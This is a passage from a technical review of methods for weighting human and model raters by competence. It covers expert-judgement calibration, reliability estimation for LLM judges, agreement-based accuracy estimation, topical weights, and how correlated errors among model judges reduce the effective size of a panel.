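Research on forecasting gives reason to be cautious about weights of any kind. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a plain average of forecasts often beats one that gives more weight to the more accurate forecasts, even though the weighted average should do better. The main explanation is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than weighting improves it, partly because even perfect weights would often help little. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers another explanation, which is that variability in the underlying forecasts can hide large differences between weighting schemes, so a comparison may show no difference even when one scheme is better.

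Studies of expert judgement give more support to weighting. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a method for questions that existing data can't answer, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Each expert first answers test questions, often about ten, from their own field. For each, they give a central estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

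The method then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do as badly as this expert by chance. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. The expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

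Researchers disagree about whether these weights work on questions that weren't used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews the early tests, including Clemen's finding that the weights beat the plain average in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) extended their earlier analysis from 28 studies to 40 and no longer found a significant advantage for the weights.

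These tests left out one question at a time, set the weights using the others, and then predicted the missing answer. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is biased against weighting. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast for tails is 50%. But leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible, so the combined forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%.

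Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and predicted the rest, averaging over every such split. The weighted forecasts beat the plain average in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, and the weighted forecasts beat the plain average in 42. Their statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54, but they scored better overall because their ranges were narrower.

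Even so, individual weights can be very unstable. In one study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight on at least one set. Seven of those eight received all the weight on some sets and none on others.

Critics doubted that developers of such methods could measure expertise well enough to justify unequal weights. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that the critics had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe's rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), insisted that only experimental evidence could settle whether unequal weights are useful.

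Cooke and colleagues later tested whether the differences between experts were just noise. They shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance would produce only two or three such panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences may be noise in about a fifth of panels.

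This is good evidence that a short test can identify better experts, although Cooke helped write both of the largest favourable analyses named here. It applies only partly to preference data, because much of the gain came from narrower ranges, and a rater who picks A or B gives no range. Each panel also answered questions from its own field, so these studies don't show whether an expert who does well on volcanoes would do equally well on nuclear safety.

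### Separate reliabilities for model raters

The reliability of models is easier to study because their judgements are cheap to collect. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) gives each model judge a separate reliability score for each criterion it rates, such as the coherence or relevance of a summary. It has no answer key, so it infers each item's quality from all the judges' ratings. A judge is reliable if its ratings rise sharply with that inferred quality. The method also adjusts for lenient and harsh judges.

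Ahn derives how many items the method needs before it beats a plain average. The accuracy lost by estimating the reliabilities is about κ/N, where N is the number of items and κ depends on the judges. The plain average loses a fixed amount, Δ, however many items there are. The weights therefore break even at

N = κ/Δ

Ahn measures accuracy as the squared correlation between the combined score and true quality. If five judges' ratings have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with true quality, perfect weights reach an accuracy of 0.793 and the plain average reaches 0.744, so Δ is 0.049. Ahn's formula gives a κ of about 1.3, so the break-even number is about 27 items.

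At that size, the weights don't reliably beat the plain average. In theory, they beat it half the time with 23 items and 90% of the time with 53. They did slightly worse in simulations, beating it 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% with 100. The break-even number also rises quickly as the judges' reliabilities become more alike. Halving the spread would make it about four times as large, or roughly 110 items for each quality.

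Ahn tested AGORA on 100 random panels of five models. With 50 items, its correlation with human ratings was 0.545 on news summaries, compared with 0.518 for the plain average. The gains were smaller on dialogue (0.728 against 0.715) and translation (0.450 against 0.441). With all the items, the gains were 0.025 on summaries, 0.026 on dialogue and 0.005 on translation.

The reliability numbers explain only part of these gains. Adding them to a version that already adjusted for lenient and harsh judges raised the correlation by 0.004 to 0.015. Ahn's main experiments don't include a version with one overall reliability per judge, so they show that weighting helps but not that each quality needs its own weight.

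Qian and colleagues did make that comparison, testing their one-number method, BT-sigma, against a variant with a separate number for each quality. They used eight small models on summaries and dialogue from two of the collections Ahn used. The table shows the average correlation with human judgements over four qualities in each collection, multiplied by 100.

| Reliability numbers | Summaries | Dialogue |
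|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| One per judge | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| One per judge for each quality | 50.6 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain came from giving each judge one number. Giving each judge a separate number for each quality helped more on some qualities, such as how engaging a reply was, where the correlation rose from 63.5 to 65.6, but it lowered the correlation for continuity from 56.3 to 54.9. Qian and colleagues conclude that one number per judge is enough for most practical purposes. Each judge made 24,000 comparisons of summaries for each quality, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain why separate numbers added so little on summaries.

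Differences between judges can be much larger. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* reports an experiment that deliberately combined two strong judges with six weaker ones. The judges' reliability numbers ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. Weighting by these numbers raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference came from the same weighting method applied to more data, which favours the weighted result.

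### Predicting reliability answer by answer

A judge's reliability may also depend on features of the answer other than its topic. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Jury-on-Demand, a system that predicts how reliable each of ten models will be on each answer. It learns from how closely the models' past scores matched human scores. Its inputs include the text's length, readability and similarity to topics such as finance and technology. For each new answer, the system averages the scores of the judges it expects to be most reliable, weighted by their predicted reliability.

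One test asked whether answers were supported by the documents they drew on. The table shows each method's Kendall correlation with human scores.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights fitted to human scores | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

Fixed weights accounted for 0.07 of the 0.10 gain over the plain average, and adapting the panel to each answer added the other 0.03. But when the judges assessed whether answers were complete, the fixed weights did worse than the plain average on all three datasets tested, while Jury-on-Demand beat the plain average by 0.03 to 0.16. One set of weights fitted to the combined data apparently suited none of the three datasets well.

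The judges' reliability varied noticeably with answer length. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as two other judges on short answers but fell well behind them on long ones, and the system learned to choose it less often for long answers. A developer who divided prompts only into medicine, law and tax would miss this difference.

### Subjects are different from qualities

Coherence and relevance are qualities of an answer, not subjects like medicine or tax. A judge could spot incoherence equally well on any subject and still know much more about medicine than about tax. BT-sigma's results are therefore only weak evidence against topical weights, and AGORA's are only weak evidence for them.

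A direct test would give the same judges questions on several subjects. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) partly does this by having eight models judge four datasets. But the datasets also differ in format. For example, the judge chooses between two answers in one dataset and grades on a three-level scale in another. A judge that did better on one dataset might just be better at that kind of task.

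Reliability can vary within a single subject. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated at 0.76 with those of human reviewers who graded blind. On whether the legal result was correct, the correlation was 0.76 for solutions written by people but only 0.62 for those written by models. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) compared a model's ratings of AI-written clinical notes with physicians' ratings. On one dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 depending on the set of criteria.

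These figures don't show whether models judge medicine better than law, because the studies used different answers, grading scales and human reviewers. Results also differ within law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that automatic grades on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of human examiners. Averaging the two legal studies into one weight for law would combine results from different models on different tasks.

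Human raters' competence probably varies more from subject to subject than models' does. A doctor may know almost nothing about tax, while a language model has learned from large amounts of text on both medicine and tax. Models can still have narrow strengths. For example, which of Gehrmann's translation judges was better depended on the direction of translation.

### How to draw the topics

Dividing the same test into more topics makes each topic's score less certain. The table is for a rater who averages 75% on 200 questions, split equally among the topics. The last column shows how much the rater's accuracy must vary between topics, as a standard deviation, for separate scores to be about as good as one overall score.

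| Number of topics | Questions per topic | Margin of error | Break-even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | ±8 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 40 | ±13 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 20 | ±19 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 10 | ±27 points | 13 points |

Broad topics are safer when tests are short, but they can hide the differences that make topical weights useful. A heart specialist might be right 95% of the time on heart disease and 65% on skin disease, and a single score of 80% for medicine would be wrong by 15 points on both. Narrower topics would fix this only if the developer had enough test questions on each. Kohlschütter and colleagues found a similar limit in web search, where narrower categories helped until they contained too few pages and links.

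A developer could start with broad topics and split one only when separate weights make better predictions on held-out questions. A rater's score on a new, narrower topic, such as heart disease, could start at their score on the broader topic, medicine, and change as evidence accumulates. Newer raters would then keep broad weights until they had been tested enough for narrow ones.

The boundaries can also be learned from the data, as in Jury-on-Demand and the expertise trees of Abels and colleagues. Learned boundaries can pick up differences nobody thought to look for, such as the effect of length. But they need many judgements with known answers or human scores, and they may not work on new material. When Li and colleagues trained their system on some domains and tested it on others, only some of the patterns carried over.

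Learned boundaries also suit models better than people. A developer can easily send long answers to whichever model handles them best. Human raters are easier to recruit by ordinary subject, because people have qualifications in medicine or law, not in the mixture of length, vocabulary and subject that an algorithm might use to group answers.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could have the same people and models judge pairs of answers in medicine, law, tax and programming, using questions whose correct answers come from an independent source. They would ask only which answer is correct, and keep length, format and difficulty as similar as possible across the four subjects. If the law answers were longer, for example, a rater who struggled with long answers might appear to struggle with law.

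Each rater would judge 400 pairs in each subject, half for setting the weights and half for testing them. The researchers would compare equal weights, one weight per rater, separate weights for each subject, and separate weights pulled towards the rater's overall score. They would do this with weights based on 20, 50 and 200 pairs per subject, and measure how often each method picked the correct answer in the test pairs.

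They could also use the shuffling test from Cooke and colleagues, randomly reassigning the subject labels among each rater's results. If separate weights did as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, the apparent differences between subjects would be noise. If one weight per rater did as well as separate weights even with 200 questions per subject, those raters wouldn't need topical weights for these subjects. If separate weights did better only with 200 questions, a developer would have to decide whether the improvement justified that much testing.

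A model could easily make 1,600 judgements, but a doctor who spent five minutes on each would need more than 130 hours. The human part of the experiment would therefore probably need many people answering fewer questions each, and the researchers would estimate the typical spread between topics from the whole group.

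## What counts as a demonstration of competence

A developer can measure a rater's competence in medicine by asking the rater medical questions, comparing the rater's verdicts with an answer key, or counting how often the rater agrees with other raters. These methods can give different results for the same rater, so the rater's weight may depend on which method the developer uses.

### Solving a problem and judging an answer to it

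Exam results are the easiest evidence of competence to get, because doctors have licences and models have benchmark scores. Using them to weight raters assumes that those who answer well also judge well. EigenBench makes a similar assumption when it gives more weight to judges whose own answers are good.

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can solve a problem can also judge answers to it, by having the same models do both. Models that solved more problems also judged pairs of answers more accurately on average. But on problems they had solved, the models still misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

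One of the problems gives the point (4, 7) on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1 and asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must be on y = f(x). Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2 and the sum is 8 + 2 = 10. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, solved this correctly. But when it judged two answers to the same problem, it called the correct answer wrong and preferred an answer of 4.

Sun and colleagues found that models are worse at solving problems when their task is to judge answers. They therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before giving a verdict. Among the problems it solved correctly, the share it misjudged fell from 37.3% to 21.1% when training rewarded both correct solutions and correct verdicts, but rose to 44.5% when training rewarded only correct solutions.

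The difference between solving problems and judging answers can distort log-odds weights. Suppose a model solves 90% of medical problems, correctly judges 80% of answer pairs for those problems, and guesses on pairs for the other 10%. Its verdicts are right 77% of the time, which gives a weight of 1.21. Using its exam score instead would give a weight of 2.20. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller now. Developers can avoid the problem by testing raters on the task they will do.

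Exams can also underrate people who recognise good answers better than they write them.

### What the rater can see

When Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, strong and weak models all judged about 95% of pairs correctly. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, similarly reports that GPT-5, given the correct answer, agreed with a rule-based grading program on 99.31% of about 70,000 answers.

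A reference answer helps human graders too. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers graded a model's answers to legal questions while consulting the official answer and the relevant documents. Their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, and the paper reports that the grading didn't need specialised legal expertise.

Showing raters the answer key therefore removes most of the differences between them that topical weights are supposed to use. A developer has to hide the key during the test to measure those differences.

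Access to the source material also matters. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well three models could find unsupported claims with and without the source documents. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The worst model with the documents scored 0.775, while the best model without them scored 0.587, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

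In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A model rater that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it could also see the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot. A rater's score on a test with documents attached is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy without them.

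References can do harm when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that, on news summaries, showing the model the original article increased the share of its reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain, probably because the model treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. They also derived numerical predictions from a theory of regulation, but most failed, so their measurements are better evidence than their explanation.

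### Whose judgements are in the key

Unlike an answer key for arithmetic, which contains facts, a key for essays contains somebody's judgements. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing tests of model raters focus mainly on whether they match human preferences, which isn't the same as being correct.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an extreme example from the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners gave one answer scores of 1, 7 and 8, while three models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The candidate had reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The strictest examiner gave minimal credit because of this omission, which the models treated as a smaller fault.

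All three models would be wrong by at least 4.5 points if the strictest examiner wrote the key, but within a point if the key were the examiners' average of 5.3. No examiner gave a score within a point of that average, so models that look highly accurate against an average may be reproducing a compromise that no expert would defend.

German law graders in *BenGER* also disagreed widely, with an average gap of 23.9 raw points between the highest and lowest scores for the same solution. The study tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a human expert. The model passed the test when people had written the solutions but failed it when models had. Since most preference data consists of models' answers, a developer who tested raters on old exam scripts could approve raters who judge models' answers poorly.

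### Scoring raters by their agreement

Agreement with other raters needs no answer key. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a procedure that uses the raters' votes to estimate the correct answers and the raters' accuracy at the same time. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, use a simple version with one accuracy figure per rater. The procedure has four steps:

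1. Guess the answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each rater against the guesses.
3. Treat those scores as accuracies and calculate how likely each answer is to be correct.
4. Score the raters again using these probabilities, and repeat until the scores stop changing.

If a doctor is right about 90% of drug questions, two generalists are each right about 70%, and their errors are independent, they would typically vote on 100 pairs of answers as shown in the table. The last column shows the result of the third step.

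| Votes | Pairs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 | 99% |
| The doctor disagrees with both generalists | 13 | 68% |
| The first generalist disagrees | 21 | 87% |
| The second generalist disagrees | 21 | 87% |

The procedure uses only the votes, not the true accuracies. The doctor agrees with the majority 87% of the time and each generalist 79%. This overstates the generalists' accuracy, because when both make the same mistake, their answer becomes the majority's and counts as correct.

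The scores correspond to odds of 6.7 to 1 for the doctor and 3.8 to 1 for each generalist. When the doctor disagrees with both generalists, the odds that the majority is right are 3.8 × 3.8 / 6.7, or 2.1 to 1, which is 68%. The same calculation gives the other percentages.

In the fourth step, each rater gets partial credit on every pair. The doctor sided with the majority on 87 pairs and against it on 13, so her new score is

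(45 × 0.99 + 13 × 0.32 + 42 × 0.87) / 100 = 85%

The same calculation gives each generalist 74%, so one round has widened the gap between the doctor and the generalists from 8 points to 11. By the seventh round, the doctor outvotes the two generalists together, and the scores eventually settle at 90%, 70% and 70%, their true accuracies.

However, the votes would look the same if the doctor were right 10% of the time, the generalists were right 30% of the time, and every correct answer were the opposite one. With two options, the developer can't rule this out from the votes, and so has to assume that raters are usually right.

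Rozza and colleagues prove that when questions have three or more options, the pattern of agreement among raters determines each rater's accuracy, even if all the raters do worse than chance. The proof requires that the raters' errors are independent, that each rater's accuracy is the same on every question, that a mistaken rater is equally likely to pick any wrong option, and that at least three raters have accuracies that differ from chance.

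Ordinary preference data has two options, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. The requirement of constant accuracy also conflicts with topical competence unless the developer runs the procedure separately for each topic.

The results can be worse when raters' errors aren't independent. If the two generalists had learned medicine from the same unreliable website and always voted alike, the procedure would score both at about 100% and the doctor at whatever rate she agreed with them. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a more flexible method that lets error rates depend on the text. It still assumes that errors are independent after accounting for the text's features, and it recommends using correct labels instead when that assumption is doubtful and people can collect them.

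### Nine small models as a jury

Rozza and colleagues tested their version on 1,560 questions about science, law, everyday reasoning, arithmetic and other subjects. They used nine models that are small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters each. Working alone, the best model answered 75.0% of the questions correctly and the worst 24.4%.

With one vote per model, the majority was right on 63.0% of the questions, well below the best model alone. Drawing eight answers from each model and counting how often it chose each option raised accuracy to 71.4%, still with equal weights. Using weights learned from agreement raised it to 76.9%.

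Weights based on the correct answers to half of the questions reached 76.2% on the rest. The difference from 76.9% could be chance, but an answer key would not have helped the developer on this test.

The learned weights helped most when the most popular answer was wrong. They raised accuracy from 37.2% to 55.5% on questions of this kind that at least one model got right. A procedure based on agreement can therefore sometimes select a well-informed minority's answer, as long as the minority's answers to other questions have given it enough weight.

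The experiment also tested topical weights. One model was right on 76.5% of multiple-choice questions and 57.5% of arithmetic problems, while another was right on 38.3% and 74.2%. Learning separate weights for the two kinds of question raised overall accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.3%. But just 120 of the 1,560 questions were arithmetic, so even a large improvement there would barely change the total.

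The procedure can also settle on a very bad solution. When Rozza and colleagues used one answer per model and began by assuming that each model was right 30% of the time, the strongest models ended up with negative weights and accuracy fell to about 9% or less. This solution fitted the votes better than the good one, so a developer without an answer key couldn't have used fit to reject it. Bad solutions of this type usually contradict the most popular answer on most questions, which could have served as a warning sign.

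The method was overconfident even when it worked. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were right, partly because the models shared wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Because the models answered questions rather than judged other models' answers, the experiment also doesn't show that the weights would work for preference data.

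### Where no answer key exists

Weights are most useful on questions the developer can't check, but those questions have no answer key from which to calculate the weights.

This is a central difficulty for human oversight of AI, because more such questions arise as models improve. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that people may struggle to assess very long or complex model outputs, and that their judgements may then stop being a reliable ground truth.

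Mathematics is an exception. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, and it works just as well on proofs that no person could follow. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof. A developer can therefore keep measuring raters' competence at mathematics even after models are better at it than every mathematician.

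Suppose instead that someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job to care for a parent. An expert could check what the answer says about pensions or benefits. But no program can check whether the advice is good, and even ten years later, the user will know how only one choice turned out. Most questions in MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots, were open-ended and had no reference answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) concluded that writing a program to check the replies would be extremely hard, and used models as judges.

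Medicine falls between the two. A clinical trial can show which of two treatments works better, but it may take years and covers only the patients who took part.

Without a reference answer, some developers judge a rater by its consistency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asked 12 models to score single answers and found that the scores changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale. But a model that gives the same scores every time may be no better a rater. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental hygiene coach, cites two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

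### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A developer could measure raters' competence on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over to questions without them. For example, a doctor's score on drug interactions would determine how much weight her ratings get on how to talk to a frightened patient. The available evidence on models gives little support for such a carryover.

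Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge mathematics, then tested it on comparisons that had a correct answer and on comparisons that recorded which reply people preferred. The table shows its results as they added other kinds of training data.

| Training data | Correct answers identified | Human preferences matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics and factual questions | 63.1% | 59.8% |
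| Both, plus human preferences | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Training on mathematics alone made the model better at identifying correct answers but worse at predicting what people liked. It became better than before at predicting people's preferences only after training on examples of them.

The eight small judges that Sun and colleagues compared show no sign of a link between scores on the two tests either. The correlation is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. All eight came from one model family and had similar scores, so a link could exist across a wider range of models.

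*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that scaling one family of models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges. Accuracy stayed at about 77% on PandaLM, a broader set. A different model came first on each set, and a third best matched the preferences of ordinary chatbot users.

These tests compare correctness with popularity, and someone good at recognising correct answers has no obvious reason to share the public's taste. The tests don't show whether competence with checkable facts carries over to uncheckable ones, which is what a developer most needs to know.

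A better test would use questions that experts can settle with several hours of work but that raters can't settle in a few minutes. The developer would set the raters' weights using easy questions on the same topic, apply those weights to the hard questions, and compare the weighted verdicts with the experts' conclusions. If the weighted verdicts agreed with the experts no more often than equal votes did, the developer would have little reason to trust the weights on questions that even experts can't settle.

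### How many expert labels a model rater can save

Expert judgements are expensive, so a developer might have experts label a few answers and a model rater label the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much this can save when the model under evaluation is at least as good as the rater.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model answers correctly. A model rater marks a very large number of answers, and experts mark a small random sample that the rater has also marked. The sample shows how far the rater's marks are off on average, and the developer corrects for this:

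estimate = rater's average mark on the large set + average of (expert's mark − rater's mark) on the small set

The best version of this method gives the rater's marks less influence when they are noisy. If ρ is the correlation between the rater's marks and the experts', the number of expert labels needed falls at best to 1 − ρ² times the original number. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the rater agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the new model is right. In that case, a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 expert labels still needs at least 500, even with unlimited marks from the rater.

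The saving is often smaller. Suppose the new model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and the rater wrongly rejects 50 of the correct answers and wrongly accepts 50 of the incorrect ones. The rater agrees with the experts 90% of the time and accepts 900 answers, which is the correct total. But ρ² is only about 0.2, so the developer would still need about 800 expert labels. The developer can't know that the rater's two kinds of error cancel out without paying for expert labels.

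The proof assumes that each mark is simply right or wrong and that the experts' sample is random. It also assumes that the method gives the correct result on average and treats the rater as a black box, without modelling which questions the rater finds hard. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for marks on a continuous scale, but only for this correction method.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, or when a strong model judges a weak one. For example, if the rater makes half as many mistakes as the new model, the number of labels needed could fall by three quarters. In experiments with right-or-wrong marks, the number fell by more than half only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

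A developer who doesn't pay for expert labels can end up ranking a worse model above a better one. Suppose a rater is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model X is right on the same 70 and 10 more, and model Y is right on the same 70 and 20 more. If the developer uses the rater's answers as the answer key, each extra correct answer counts as a mistake, and each question that the model and the rater both get wrong counts as correct. X then scores 90 and Y scores 80, even though Y answered more questions correctly.

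The same limit applies to human raters and to panels, so topical weights may be useful here. In the earlier example of one specialist and four generalists, a majority vote was right 84.2% of the time and the weighted vote 90.4%. If the new model is right on 88% of yes-or-no medical questions, the majority vote can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. The weighted panel makes 0.8 times as many mistakes as the new model, so it could at best reduce the number to 40% of the original. The developer would first need expert labels to test whether the panel is right 90.4% of the time.

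## Shared errors among model raters

A rater's log-odds weight depends on how often the rater is right, but not on whether other raters make the same mistakes. This matters for model raters, because their mistakes often coincide.

The medical specialist, who is right 90% of the time, is narrowly outvoted by four generalists who are each right 65% of the time. Suppose the four generalists are copies of one model and always give the same answer. Each copy would still score 65% on a test and get a weight of 0.62, for a combined weight of 2.48. But four identical votes provide no more evidence than one, so their combined weight should be 0.62, well below the specialist's 2.20. If the specialist's errors are independent of the model's, the specialist is right in 83% of their disagreements, yet the weighted vote sides with the model every time.

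Log-odds weighting made this panel right 90.4% of the time when the generalists were independent. If the generalists are instead four copies of one generalist, the panel is right only 65% of the time, even though the developer has measured every rater's accuracy correctly. Following the specialist alone would give 90%.

### The effective number of raters

Real models are rarely exact copies, so a developer needs to measure how far their errors overlap. To calculate the error correlation between two raters, the developer records 1 for each question a rater gets wrong and 0 for each one it gets right, then correlates the two raters' lists. The correlation is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions and 0 if knowing one rater's errors doesn't help predict the other's. Two raters who are each wrong on a third of the questions would both be wrong on 11% of them if their errors were independent,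 and on 20% if the correlation were 0.39.

For k raters whose errors have an average correlation of c,

effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging k independent raters divides the variance of their error by k. When the errors are correlated, some of the variance doesn't cancel out, and the average is only as reliable as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent raters, where c is the correlation between raters' errors. This number is k when c is 0 and 1 when c is 1. It approaches 1/c as raters are added, so with a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand raters would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

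If the four generalists' errors had a correlation of 0.39, the four would be equivalent to 1.84 independent raters. Reducing their combined weight in proportion gives 1.14, about half the specialist's weight. This correction is rough, but by the same calculation, any correlation above about 0.04 should change the result in the specialist's favor.

### Nine models worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much errors overlap among nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets.

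Three of the datasets belong to a collection in which 100 people labelled every question, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the rater decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the rater picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. The fourth dataset, RewardBench, is the closest to preference data. The rater picks the better of two answers, and each comparison has a fixed correct choice.

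| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of raters | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The majority vote barely beat the best model there and did worse than it on the other three datasets. A developer would need an answer key to pick the best model in advance, so the vote could still be useful without one.

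The last row comes from a simulation. For the questions with human labels, Kohli measured how often each model gave each label on easy, medium and hard questions, judging difficulty by how much people had disagreed. He then simulated nine models that voted independently at those rates. The real panel fell short of the simulated one by 22.0 points on MNLI, 14.0 on SNLI, 7.6 on AlphaNLI and 6.8 on RewardBench. Because the simulation accounts for difficulty, the shortfall isn't just due to every model finding the same questions hard, although three levels can't capture everything that makes a question hard.

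Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence of a correct label than agreement among independent raters would be. When all nine chose the same label on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected rate of more than 99.9% for independent raters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

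Some of these errors may be defensible, because 36 of the 51 questions came from the third on which people disagreed most, where the most common label isn't necessarily the only reasonable one. But disputed labels can't explain most of the overlap. The effective number of raters was only 2.67 on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Among the datasets, it was lowest on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on a human majority.

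Kohli then tried to recover the lost accuracy by reweighting the models. Weighting each model by its accuracy on other questions, measured with the correct labels, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. The Dawid-Skene procedure, which estimates each model's accuracy from its agreement with the others, gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 on MNLI. The AlphaNLI gain was the largest from either method and closed just under 11% of the shortfall.

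Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' answers left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94.

People's errors were correlated too, but less so. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 5.8 independent raters on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which implies correlations between 0.08 and 0.16. These figures probably overstate how independent people are. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the pool for each question, so the estimate leaves out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. It also misses mistakes that most people make, because it treats the most common human label as correct.

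### Law, rubrics and a panel of 32

Kohli's models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of his questions were about short pairs of sentences. Studies with newer models and other tasks have found similar overlap.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

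Models can choose the same wrong option because they learned the same falsehood or because the question is flawed. Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian test referred to a document the models hadn't seen, and one offered "thirty percent (10%)" as an option. Fixing such questions would remove some of the shared errors without changing the models.

Raters that work differently might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by comparing two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted grade and write no text, with three language models that reason before answering. All five models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as grammar or relevance.

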